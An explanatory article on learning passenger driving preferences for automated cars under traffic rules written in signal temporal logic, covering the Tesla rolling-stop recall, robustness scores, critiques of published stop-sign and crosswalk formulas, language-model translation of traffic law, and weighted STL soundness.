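# Learning Driving Preferences Under Signal Temporal Logic Rules

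## Driving preferences, traffic rules and the logic that states them

An automated car can brake early or late, follow the car ahead closely or at a distance, and overtake with more or less room. Researchers call the pattern of such choices a driving style, and passengers prefer different styles. Preference learning, a branch of machine learning, infers what people want from the choices they make. Ruya Karagulle and Necmiye Ozay of the University of Michigan, with colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, have combined preference learning with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. They write the traffic rules as an STL formula, attach adjustable weights to its parts, and look for the weights that best match a person's choices between pairs of drives. Whatever the weights, a drive that breaks the rules cannot rank above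 one that follows them.

The logic is included because some people prefer driving that the law forbids. The standard example is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at a stop sign, looks around and carries on without fully stopping. A passenger may well prefer this to a full stop because it is smoother and saves a few seconds. A system that learned only from that passenger's choices would learn to make rolling stops.

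### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla once offered this preference as a setting. In October 2020 it released a "rolling stop" function to early users of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Beta). According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), the company's formal notice of the defect to the US government, the function let the car pass through an all-way-stop intersection, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 miles per hour without first stopping. The owner had to have enabled the function in the software's profile settings, and the car had to be travelling below that speed. The system had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition failed, the car came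 to a complete stop.

These are roughly the checks a considerate human driver makes before rolling through a stop sign. The manoeuvre still violates most state laws, as the trade publication Motor Authority pointed out. Tesla met twice in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, and then decided to recall all 53,822 cars with the software. It knew of no collision, injury or death connected with the function. NHTSA wrote in its acknowledgement, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. The remedy was a software update that disabled the function for everybody, including the owners who had chosen it. A feature that broke a traffic rule on purpose therefore counted as a safety defect even without measured harm, regardless of how many customers wanted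 it or how carefully its engineers had limited its use.

When Tesla recalled 362,758 cars in February 2023, the recall notice again listed failure to come to a complete stop among its examples, Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), mostly concerns cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes, which look more like malfunctions than driving preferences. Nine days later, Tesla reintroduced a profile called "Mad Max", which is more relevant here. According to its release notes, it drives faster and changes lanes more often. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that videos on social media showed cars in this mode rolling through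 stop signs within a day of its release. Such videos are weaker evidence than a manufacturer's own filing, but the regulator did ask Tesla for information about the mode, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*.

### Three requirements for a preference learner

What should a method for learning driving preferences be able to do, if it is to avoid this outcome? Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, name three properties:

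- **Expressivity.** The model must be rich enough to capture the preferences people have.
- **Safety.** The model must prefer a drive that follows the rules to one that violates them, even when the training data contain few violations.
- **Usability in control design.** The learned model must fit easily into controller synthesis, the computation of control inputs that make a system satisfy a specification.

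Researchers cannot easily collect real drives in which a car runs a stop sign, and they have good reasons not to stage them. An ordinary statistical learner trained only on lawful drives has no information about unlawful ones, so its scores for them are extrapolations. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, add that existing methods generally assume that users demonstrate and prefer safe options. That assumption fails whenever users cannot judge safety reliably, which is often true of passengers crossing an intersection.

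A model expressive enough to capture every driving preference would also capture a preference for rolling stops, so expressivity conflicts with safety. The Michigan group prioritises safety. Its model has to capture preferences among lawful drives but is not meant to reproduce a preference for unlawful ones.

### Asking for choices between pairs

People can express driving preferences by rating each drive on a scale, ranking a set of drives from best to worst, or demonstrating how they like to drive. The method described here relies mainly on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two drives and chooses the one they prefer. This is easy because the person doesn't have to score each drive, but each answer provides at most one bit of information. A method that handles pairs can also handle rankings, because any ranking can be broken down into pairwise comparisons. For example, a ranking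 of ten drives contains 45 pairs.

To learn from such answers, a researcher needs a link between the scores that a model assigns to drives and the choices that people make. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Ernst Zermelo first documented it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts. If drive A has the score r(A) and drive B the score r(B), then

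P(the person chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Suppose that A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the probability of choosing A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, because it depends only on their difference. Doubling the scores to 4 and 2 raises the probability to about 0.88, although their order stays the same. The order of the scores therefore represents which option the person prefers, and the size of the gap represents how strongly they prefer it.

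In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues interpret a probability near 0 or 1 as a strong opinion and one near 0.5 as indecision. They take the score from the weighted traffic-rule formula, while other researchers typically take it from a list of numerical features of the drive. During learning, the researcher knows the person's answers and looks for the scores that make those answers likely.

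### Why passengers are asked and not copied

One way to personalize an automated car is to record how its owner drives and imitate it. Much of the work on personalization has taken this approach, and some still does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, start from the expectation that people want an automated car whose driving style closely resembles their own.

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that expectation on 15 students. Each participant first drove a simulated course, then returned on a later date to ride as a passenger while the car performed several of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell participants that their own driving was included, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to disguise it. Participants preferred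 a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 percent favoured the style they believed was closest to their own driving, but 46 to 67 percent failed to identify the style that actually was.

The effect was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks when each was analyzed separately. On one task, in which a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, the participants' average choice was more aggressive than their own driving. The study had few participants, most of them under 25, and the simulator gave no sensation of motion.

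A newer experiment avoids the last of these limits. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 14 people in a car cabin on a moving platform, had them drive a motorway manually, and then let them adjust the automated driving from a screen until it suited them. The automated driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, kept larger gaps to the car ahead, and stayed closer to the centre of the lane. Part of the difference may come from the controller rather than from preference, since participants could not adjust lane position. They could adjust following distance, so the larger gaps are harder to attribute to the controller.

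Not every study agrees. A literature summary on Encyclopedia.pub lists one experiment in which participants preferred their own driving style and another in which aggressive drivers showed no clear preference. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) treats the question as unconfirmed, and notes that researchers who copy manual driving generally judge the copy by how closely it matches the original and don't ask drivers whether they like it.

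Asking people to choose between drives is useful however this dispute ends, because they can choose drives like their own or gentler ones. Demonstrations serve only people who want the car to drive as they do. As Basu and colleagues observe, people can easily show how they drive but may be unable to show how they want to be driven. Demonstrations also include drivers' habits at stop signs, which may break traffic rules.

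### Signals, predicates and operators

The preferences come from comparisons, but the rules must come from another source. They are written in signal temporal logic so that a computer can evaluate them on any drive.

A signal is a record of measured quantities over time. For a drive, it might hold the position and speed of the ego vehicle, the car whose behaviour is in question, every tenth of a second. If s is the signal, s(t) is the list of values at time step t. In STL, a predicate is a test on those values at a single step, written as a function that must be at least zero. "The speed v is no more than 13 metres per second" becomes 13 − v ≥ 0. "The car has not passed the stop line" becomes x_line − x ≥ 0, where x is the car's position along the road.

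Predicates combine through the ordinary words of logic ("not", "and", "or") and through three operators that refer to time:

- *Always* φ means that the condition φ holds at every step. A speed limit is a rule of this kind.
- *Eventually* φ means that φ holds at one step at least. A car that must come to rest somewhere before an intersection has an "eventually" in its specification.
- φ₁ *until* φ₂ means that φ₂ holds at some step and that φ₁ holds at every step before it. A car that must stay behind a crosswalk until the pedestrian has left it obeys an "until".

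Each temporal operator can have an interval [a, b], which restricts it to the period from a to b steps after the present one. Without an interval, it covers the rest of the signal. The operators also nest, so "eventually always φ" describes a drive in which φ becomes true at some point and stays true. The official grammar contains only "true", predicates, "not", "and" and "until", and defines the other operators from them. For instance, "eventually φ" is "true until φ", and "always φ" is "not eventually not φ".

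### Robustness

Under the definition so far, a drive either satisfies a formula or violates it, which means two lawful drives would always tie in a ranking. STL therefore also defines a number, the robustness, which measures by how much a signal satisfies a formula (when positive) or violates it (when negative). Karagulle and colleagues use the traditional definition, which computes a formula's robustness from that of its parts, starting with the innermost. The definition is as follows, where ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of formula φ at step t.

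| Formula | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|
| predicate f ≥ 0 | f(s(t)), the value of the function itself |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| always φ, over [a, b] | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually φ, over [a, b] | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ₁ until φ₂, over [a, b] | the maximum over t′ from t + a to t + b of: the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the lowest ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t up to, but not including, t′ |

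The robustness of the whole drive is the value at step 0. "And" and "always" take a minimum because a requirement with several parts is only as well satisfied as its least satisfied part. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum because it is enough to satisfy one alternative, or to satisfy the requirement at one moment.

Karagulle and colleagues illustrate the definition with a signal of two quantities over four time steps, s₁ = (1, −1, −2, −2) and s₂ = (1, 1, 1, 2), and the formula "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)". The formula requires at least one step where s₁ is zero or less and s₂ is zero or more. The calculation finds the two predicate values at each step, then takes the smaller one for the "and".

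| Step | −s₁ | s₂ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The outer operator is "eventually", so the last operation takes the maximum of the right-hand column, max(−1, 1, 1, 2) = 2. The signal satisfies the formula with a margin of 2, set at step 3. This margin is called "robustness" because any disturbance that shifts each value by less than 2 leaves the formula satisfied. Both predicates would still be positive at step 3. If the outer operator were "always", the last operation would be a minimum, and the result would be −1, a violation caused by the value at step 0.

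"Until" is the hardest of the operators to picture, so a made-up example helps. A car's distance short of a crosswalk is (6, 3, 2, −1) metres at steps 0 to 3, so the car is on the crosswalk at the end. A pedestrian's distance clear of the car's path is (−2, −1, 1, 3) metres, where a negative number means the pedestrian is still in the way. The formula is "the car is short of the crosswalk until the pedestrian is clear". Each step is given the smaller of two numbers, the pedestrian's margin at that step and the car's lowest margin before it. Step 2 gives the smaller of 1 and 3, which is 1, and step 3 gives the smaller of 3 and 2, which is 2. Steps 0 and 1 give negative numbers. The formula's value is the maximum over the steps, 2. The car's entry onto the crosswalk at step 3 does not lower this value, because the pedestrian is clear by then.

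Plain robustness is a crude measure of what people like. A minimum over time keeps only the worst moment of a drive, so a car that comes close to the speed limit once scores the same as a car that stays there for a minute. A minimum over several rules also compares raw numbers regardless of their units. A margin of 2 metres to a stop line counts the same as a margin of 2 metres per second under a speed limit, and switching from metres to feet would change the comparison. The Michigan group adjusts such comparisons to a particular person by putting positive weights on the parts of the formula and on its time steps.

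### Soundness

Robustness is useful for safety because it is sound: a positive score implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score implies that the signal violates it. This follows from the table of definitions. A predicate's value is positive only when the predicate holds. "And" takes the smaller of two values, which is positive only when both are, and "or" takes the larger, which is positive when at least one is. Negation flips the sign, turning satisfaction into violation. The same reasoning applies to each operator in turn, up to the whole formula.

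Soundness does not determine whether a score of exactly zero means that a rule is satisfied or violated, and this case arises surprisingly often in driving rules. A full stop requires v = 0, which in STL is "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0". The score is the smaller of v and −v, which is never positive, so a car that has stopped perfectly gets 0, the highest possible score. A formula for stop signs must therefore be modified before its scores can distinguish one lawful stop from another.

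A drive that violates the formula scores zero or less, and a drive that satisfies it scores zero or more, so the rolling stop can never score higher than the lawful drive. The two can tie only at zero. If a passenger says they prefer the rolling stop, no admissible score can reproduce that answer, so the method of Karagulle and colleagues matches as many of the answers as it can.

This guarantees only that lawful drives rank above unlawful ones. If a lawful drive scores 0.5 and an unlawful one −0.5, the chance that a person picks the unlawful drive is still about 27 percent under the Bradley–Terry model, which is reasonable because people do sometimes pick it. The ranking determines what the car should aim for.

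From the written rule to the finished drive, the procedure has these steps:

1. Write the traffic rules for a driving scenario as an STL formula.
2. Attach positive weights to the parts and time steps of the formula, leaving their values open.
3. Decide which rules take priority where they can conflict.
4. Show a person pairs of rule-keeping drives and record the choices.
5. Find the weights that reproduce as many of those choices as possible.
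6. Compute control inputs that give the car a high-scoring drive.
7. Check the resulting drive against the rules.

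## Writing the driving rules as formulas

The guarantee that lawful drives rank above unlawful ones holds only for the law as written in the formula. If an engineer forgets a rule or gets an inequality backwards, the guarantee applies to the incorrect formula. The published formulas are short enough to check clause by clause. They use □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", U for "until", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then". An interval follows its operator, as in □[0,1]. Below, x is the car's position along the road, increasing in the direction of travel, and v is its speed.

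### The stop sign

In their 2023 paper, Karagulle and colleagues write the rule for an intersection with a stop sign as

◇□(x − x_stop ≥ 0 ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0),

where x_stop is the position of the sign. The first part requires the car to come to rest on a particular side of the sign and to remain there. The last clause forbids reversing.

If x increases along the road, the inequality in the formula is reversed. The paper's text requires the car to stop before the sign, but x − x_stop ≥ 0 holds when the car is level with the sign or past it. Its pedestrian rule uses the opposite inequality, x − x_cross ≤ 0, for "before the crosswalk". Either x decreases along the road in the stop-sign recordings, or the inequality is a misprint. Under the convention used here, the clause should be x_stop − x ≥ 0. Soundness does not prevent this kind of error. Under the printed version, a car that stops 3 metres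 into the intersection has a margin of 3 on this clause, while a car that stops 1 metre short has a margin of −1.

"Eventually always" is also stricter than the law, because the car must stay at rest until the recording ends. This works for a simulated clip that ends at the stop sign, but a car that stops properly and then crosses the intersection violates the formula.

The group's 2024 paper covers an intersection with both a stop sign and a pedestrian. Karagulle and colleagues write the stop as ◇□[0,1](v = 0), which requires the car to be at rest for one second at some point in the drive, assuming the interval is in seconds. If it were in time steps, the car would need to be at rest for only two consecutive samples. The car may now drive on after stopping, but the clause doesn't specify where it must stop. The scenario's caption describes the rule as stopping before the sign, yet a car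 that waits in a queue 40 metres back and then rolls past the sign satisfies the clause.

One repair is to ask for a one-second stop within a set distance before the sign, say 3 metres:

◇□[0,1](v = 0 ∧ x_stop − x ≥ 0 ∧ 3 − (x_stop − x) ≥ 0).

A few invented test drives show how the versions differ.

| Drive | Lawful? | 2023, as printed | 2023, sign corrected | 2024 | One second within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
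| Stops 1 m short and stays there | yes | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Stops 1 m short for 2 s, then drives on | yes | violated | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Stops 3 m past the sign and stays there | no | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Stops 40 m back, then rolls past the sign | no | violated | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Never stops | no | violated | violated | violated | violated |

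These faults probably did little harm in the experiments, where people saw only drives that the researchers had already selected as lawful. They matter more once a controller computes new drives from the formula, because it can then produce a drive that satisfies the formula but breaks the rule the formula was meant to express.

### Clauses that can never score above zero

The clause v = 0 scores at most 0, even for a perfect stop, so a stop rule that contains it can't score above 0. Multiplying by a positive weight doesn't change a score of 0. All lawful drives therefore tie, and the learner can't rank them. Karagulle and colleagues found that such formulas are common in driving, where rules often involve a full stop or a yes-or-no fact about a pedestrian or a traffic light.

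Their remedy adds a Boolean signal b to the recording. At each step, b is +∞ if v = 0 and −∞ otherwise, and b replaces the equality in the formula. When the clause holds, its +∞ doesn't affect the minimum, so it has no influence on the score. When it fails, the minimum is −∞. With the corrected position clause and b, a car that comes to rest 2 metres before the sign scores min(2, +∞) = 2 at every step of the stop, and "eventually always" selects that final stretch. A car that rests half a metre before the sign scores 0.5, so the two lawful stops now have different scores.

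The clause against reversing, □(v ≥ 0), causes the same problem in the 2023 formula. Its robustness is the lowest speed in the drive, which is 0 for any car that stops. If only v = 0 is replaced, the robustness of the whole formula still can't exceed 0, so this clause has to become Boolean too. The paper mentions only the first replacement. Its learned weights did distinguish between lawful drives, so the experiments presumably handled □(v ≥ 0) differently from the printed formula.

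With this repair, a car that creeps past the sign at walking pace and a car that passes at full speed both score −∞, so the formula can no longer rank one violation as worse than the other. The Bradley–Terry model also now gives a probability of zero that anyone would choose a rolling stop over a full stop, although some people plainly would. For two drives that both score −∞, the model's fraction becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

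A small tolerance would avoid the infinities. If "stopped" means 0.1 − v ≥ 0, with v in metres per second, a car at rest has a margin of 0.1, one creeping at 0.5 has −0.4, and one passing at 5 has −4.9. Faster violations still get lower margins, but every lawful drive's margin is capped at 0.1 times the clause's weight. The rule needs some tolerance anyway, because speed sensors rarely read exactly zero.

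### The pedestrian crossing

The pedestrian rule in the 2023 paper is conditional:

□[(p ∧ x − x_cross ≤ 0) ⇒ ((x − x_cross ≤ 0) U ¬p) ∧ (v ≤ v_lim)].

Here p is a Boolean signal for a pedestrian on the crosswalk, x_cross is the position of the crosswalk, and v_lim is a speed limit. At every step, if a pedestrian is present and the car is short of the crosswalk, the car must stay short of it until the pedestrian has gone, and its speed at that step must not exceed v_lim. The speed limit applies only while this condition holds, because "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "if … then", although the printed brackets would also permit a reading in which the limit applies throughout the drive.

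"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). When no pedestrian is present, −ρ(A) is +∞ and the rule imposes no constraint at that step. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crosswalk at steps 0, 1 and 2 and clear of it at step 3. At steps 0, 1 and 2, the car is 12, 7 and 4 metres short of the crosswalk and its speed is 6, 4 and 2 metres per second. The value of v_lim is 8.

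| Step | Closest approach before the pedestrian clears | Speed margin | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

"Always" takes the minimum, so the drive scores 2. The speed at the first step sets this score, and the car could have stopped a metre or two further from the pedestrian without changing it. A passenger who mainly cares about that distance needs weights that shrink the distance margin relative to the speed margin, so that the distance margin becomes the minimum.

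The 2024 version, with d for the distance to the pedestrian, a for acceleration and j for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), is

□(d ≥ 2) ∧ ◇□[0,1](v = 0) ∧ □(a ≤ 10 ∧ j ≤ 30).

The first two clauses are the traffic rule. Karagulle and colleagues call the last one a comfort specification and acknowledge that any car driven reasonably satisfies it. Its acceleration limit of 10 m/s² is slightly more than the acceleration of free fall. The clause is still useful because, once the stop has become Boolean, the only numerical value left in the traffic rule is the distance to the pedestrian. Two drives that keep the same distance at every step would score the same under that rule, even if one were smooth and the other jerky. The comfort clause adds acceleration and jerk to the score and gives the learner more weights to adjust.

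As a side effect, exceeding a comfort limit violates the formula just as hitting a pedestrian does. Suppose a car brakes so abruptly that its jerk reaches 40, but stays 3 metres clear of the pedestrian. Without weights, it scores 30 − 40 = −10. A car that brakes gently and touches the pedestrian scores 0 − 2 = −2, so the collision ranks higher. This is consistent with soundness because both scores are negative. Preventing it requires an order of priority among the rules, which a later section covers. Also, if a is negative during braking, the clause a ≤ 10 limits only how hard the car speeds up, not how hard it brakes.

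### Overtaking

For overtaking on a highway, the 2024 paper uses

□(d ≥ 2) ∧ □(d_lat ≥ 0) ∧ □(d_long ≥ 0) ∧ □(v_rel ≥ 0).

The traffic rule is again a minimum distance, here to the car being overtaken. The other clauses concern the ego vehicle's lateral and longitudinal distance from that car and its relative speed. Karagulle and colleagues say that any completed safe overtake trivially satisfies these clauses, and they add them for flexibility, as with comfort.

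Whether they provide it depends on how one measures the distances. The ego vehicle starts behind the other car and finishes in front, so a signed longitudinal distance would change sign during the overtake. The clause can hold in every overtake only if the distance is unsigned, but an unsigned distance falls to zero as the cars draw level. The lateral distance is close to zero while the ego vehicle is still behind the other car in the same lane. Unless these quantities include some offset, the tie near zero returns.

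The formula also omits the enforced speed limit mentioned in the caption, so an overtake at any speed counts as lawful. It doesn't require the ego vehicle to end up in front either. This second omission makes no difference when people compare recordings of completed overtakes, but a controller could satisfy the formula by following the other car at a slightly higher speed until the recording ends.

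### Formalizing traffic law

Karagulle and colleagues wrote their formulas, which they call "candidate" rule sets, for particular scenarios. Other researchers start from the legal text. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) separates the work into codification, which puts the rule into logical form, and concretization, which gives each predicate an exact meaning. For the stop sign, choosing "eventually" is codification, and deciding that "at the sign" means within 3 metres is concretization. The paper also divides each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. The premise matters once a drive is longer than a single scenario. In a simulation from *Inference and synthesis of temporal logic properties for autonomous systems* (Aasi, 2024), the car drives under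 a default limit of 30 kilometres per hour, and the stop-sign and traffic-light rules become active partway through.

The most systematic formalizations concern German law. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) derives highway rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) does the same for intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, and evaluates the rules on recorded traffic. The intersection rules are written in metric temporal logic, a relative of STL whose basic statements are either true or false. To use them for preference learning, an engineer would have to replace each basic statement with a function that measures the margin by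 which it holds or fails.

The court decisions are needed because the statutes are vague. For example, German law requires a "sufficient distance" to the car ahead. According to the survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, the highway formalization made this concrete with court interpretations and standard formulas such as "half the speedometer", which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 50 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. The 2-metre clause in the overtaking formula is plausible as a gap between cars side by side but far too short as a following distance at that speed.

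Other thresholds come from observed behaviour. Manas and colleagues describe one project that analyzed hundreds of lane changes to determine how much lateral deviation normally counts as interference, and another that allows 5 percent over the speed limit to match how the police enforce it. With preference learning, the engineer who sets a threshold also decides, before any passenger is asked, which preferences the car may satisfy. Under a limit of 50, the car can learn a passenger's preference for travelling at 52 only if the formula includes the tolerance. Otherwise, driving at 52 is a violation and ranks below every lawful drive.

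Exceptions raise a similar problem. A driver may not cross a solid line except, with caution, to pass a stalled vehicle. Esterle and colleagues put exceptions in the premise, which here gives □(¬blocked ⇒ ¬crossing): whenever no stalled vehicle blocks the lane, the car does not cross the line. If the formula omits the exception, a legal pass scores below zero and the car ranks it below waiting behind the stalled vehicle. If the exception is too broad, the formula may allow the car to cross the line to pass a parked delivery van. "With caution" is also vague and has to be defined with numbers. Exceptions vary by jurisdiction, so a formula is valid only in the one it was written for. Turning right on a red light, for example, is legal in most US states and illegal in some countries. When two rules conflict and no exception resolves the conflict, the car has to follow the one with higher priority.

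### Translation by language models

Formalizing a whole traffic code by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it with large language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate German traffic law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. However, most accuracy figures for translation into STL come from engineering requirements, not statutes.

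Typical errors resemble those in the hand-written formulas. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows a fine-tuned model translating "remains" as "eventually". Another requirement says to brake if the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse gear. The model leaves out the gear condition, so the car would also have to brake for obstacles behind it while driving forwards. Units also cause errors. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes conversions, such as 200 knots to 102.89 metres per second, to a calculator so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

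A translator can also get the logic right and attach it to the wrong quantities. In tests reported in *GinSign* (2025), an earlier system, Lang2LTL, produced the correct logical structure for every traffic-light instruction, but only 73.6 percent of its formulas also referred to the right objects. For warehouse instructions the figure was 38.8 percent. Both tests used linear temporal logic, which has no numerical thresholds to get wrong. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer translators that produce only grammatical formulas. The paper notes that a grammatical formula may still have the wrong meaning, and the stop rule with its reversed sign is an example.

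The largest recent improvement came from letting the user correct the result. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), a model writes a formula, translates it back into plain language and shows the translation to the user, who accepts it or explains what is wrong. Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements that experts had written for driving, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The table compares their best results with earlier ones. DeepSTL and STL-Bench are collections of requirements paired with correct formulas.

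| Test | System | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSTL, exact match | RESTL | 59.9% |
| DeepSTL, exact match | GPT-5.4 | 51.5% |
| DeepSTL, exact match | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% |
| DeepSTL, exact match | ReasonSTL, small model trained for the task | 81.4% |
| STL-Bench in English, judged by people | ReasonSTL and Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% each |
| 500 expert requirements, one attempt | Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% |
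| 500 expert requirements, with corrections | Qwen3.7-Max | 99.2% |

The rows use different requirements and standards, so they do not form a single trend. In the last row, a language model played the user. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found 629 correct. When human users worked with 40 of the requirements, the four strongest models reached an accepted formula in 92.5 to 100 percent of sessions.

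Translating the formula back into English would probably have exposed the reversed sign, since "the car comes to rest at or beyond the stop sign" is easy to recognize as wrong. But the procedure relies on a user who knows what the requirement means. Of the 500 requirements, 43 lacked a necessary detail such as a threshold or time limit, which the people who wrote them could supply. Nobody in the session can do that for "sufficient distance" in a statute. An engineer can only confirm that the formula matches their own reading, which a court may not share. Manas and colleagues consider it safer for legal experts to write rules in a restricted form of English that a program converts to logic in a fixed way.

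Asking the user questions before translation also helps, but it doesn't remove the need to read the resulting formula. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) detects missing details and double meanings with an average accuracy of 90.9 percent and asks the user about them. In its worked example, the user says that signal x₂ should decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when signal x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The printed formula instead requires x₂ to be below 0.5 and counts the 30 seconds from the start of the recording.

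For one intersection or one overtake, an expert can write the few necessary clauses and test them on a handful of drives. Automatic translation is more attractive for a whole traffic code or for several countries, but the measures used to judge its quality are not quite suited to preference learning. RESTL rewards a model for keeping its formulas about as short as the reference formula, and the human judges of ReasonSTL accepted any logically equivalent version. A comfort clause that every reasonable drive satisfies looks redundant by these standards, but it adds weights and changes which drives the formula can rank above others.

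## What the weights can and cannot change

Plain robustness ranks drives in the same order for every passenger. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL), which lets the order vary by attaching positive weights to the operators of an STL formula. Each part of an "and" or an "or" has a weight, and so does each time step of an "always" or an "eventually", but predicates and "not" have none. A drive satisfies the weighted formula exactly when it satisfies the plain one, so the weights affect only the robustness.

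### Weighted robustness

Karagulle and colleagues combine weights and scores in the simplest way. They multiply each score by its weight before taking the minimum or maximum.

| Formula | Weighted robustness |
|---|---|
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of w₁ × score of φ₁ and w₂ × score of φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the same two products |
| always φ | the minimum, over the time steps, of the step's weight × score of φ at that step |
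| eventually φ | the maximum of the same products |

The "until" operator has two weights per step. One multiplies the score of φ₂ at that step, and the other multiplies the lowest score of φ₁ before it.

The earlier four-step example, "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)", scored 2 without weights. Karagulle and colleagues then give the two parts of the "and" weights of 1 and 2, and the four steps of the "eventually" weights of 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

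| Step | 1 × (−s₁) | 2 × s₂ | Smaller | Step weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The maximum of the last column is 6. Step 2 now sets the score, where step 3 set it before.

Weights on time steps can express a preference for something to happen early. Mehdipour and colleagues compare two signals that each reach the value 1 for a single step, one near the start of the window and the other at its end. Plain robustness gives them equal scores, while weights that decrease over time give the early one a higher score. Such weights still give the early signal the same score as one that rises at the same time but stays high for three steps, because the maximum keeps only one value. Mehdipour and colleagues also define a weighted score that uses averages to distinguish these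 two signals.

The ranking depends only on the proportions between weights. In the example, halving the weights of the "and" and doubling the step weights leaves the score at 6. Dividing the step weights by 6 then divides every drive's score by 6 and leaves the order unchanged. The weights are now (0.5, 1) for the "and" and (0.5, 0.1, 1, 0.4) for the steps. Karagulle and colleagues prove that weights no larger than 1 can always reproduce the same preferences, so the later search for weights can stay within that limit. However, the rescaling shrinks the gaps between scores, which would move the choice probabilities in a Bradley–Terry model towards 0.5.

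### Why no weights can promote a violation

Multiplying a number by a positive weight never changes its sign. The proof therefore follows the earlier argument for soundness, working outward from the predicates:

1. A predicate has no weight, so its weighted score equals its plain score.
2. "Not" reverses the sign of both scores.
3. "And" takes a minimum and "or" a maximum. The signs of the parts alone determine the sign of either result, and the weights change only the size of the parts.
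4. "Always" and "eventually" are an "and" and an "or" over time steps, and "until" combines the two.

The weighted score of the whole formula therefore has the same sign as the plain score, so no weights can rank a drive that violates the rules above one that obeys them. Mehdipour and colleagues state more generally that a weighted score is sound if and only if each combining function is "sign-consistent", meaning that its result always has the same sign as the plain minimum or maximum.

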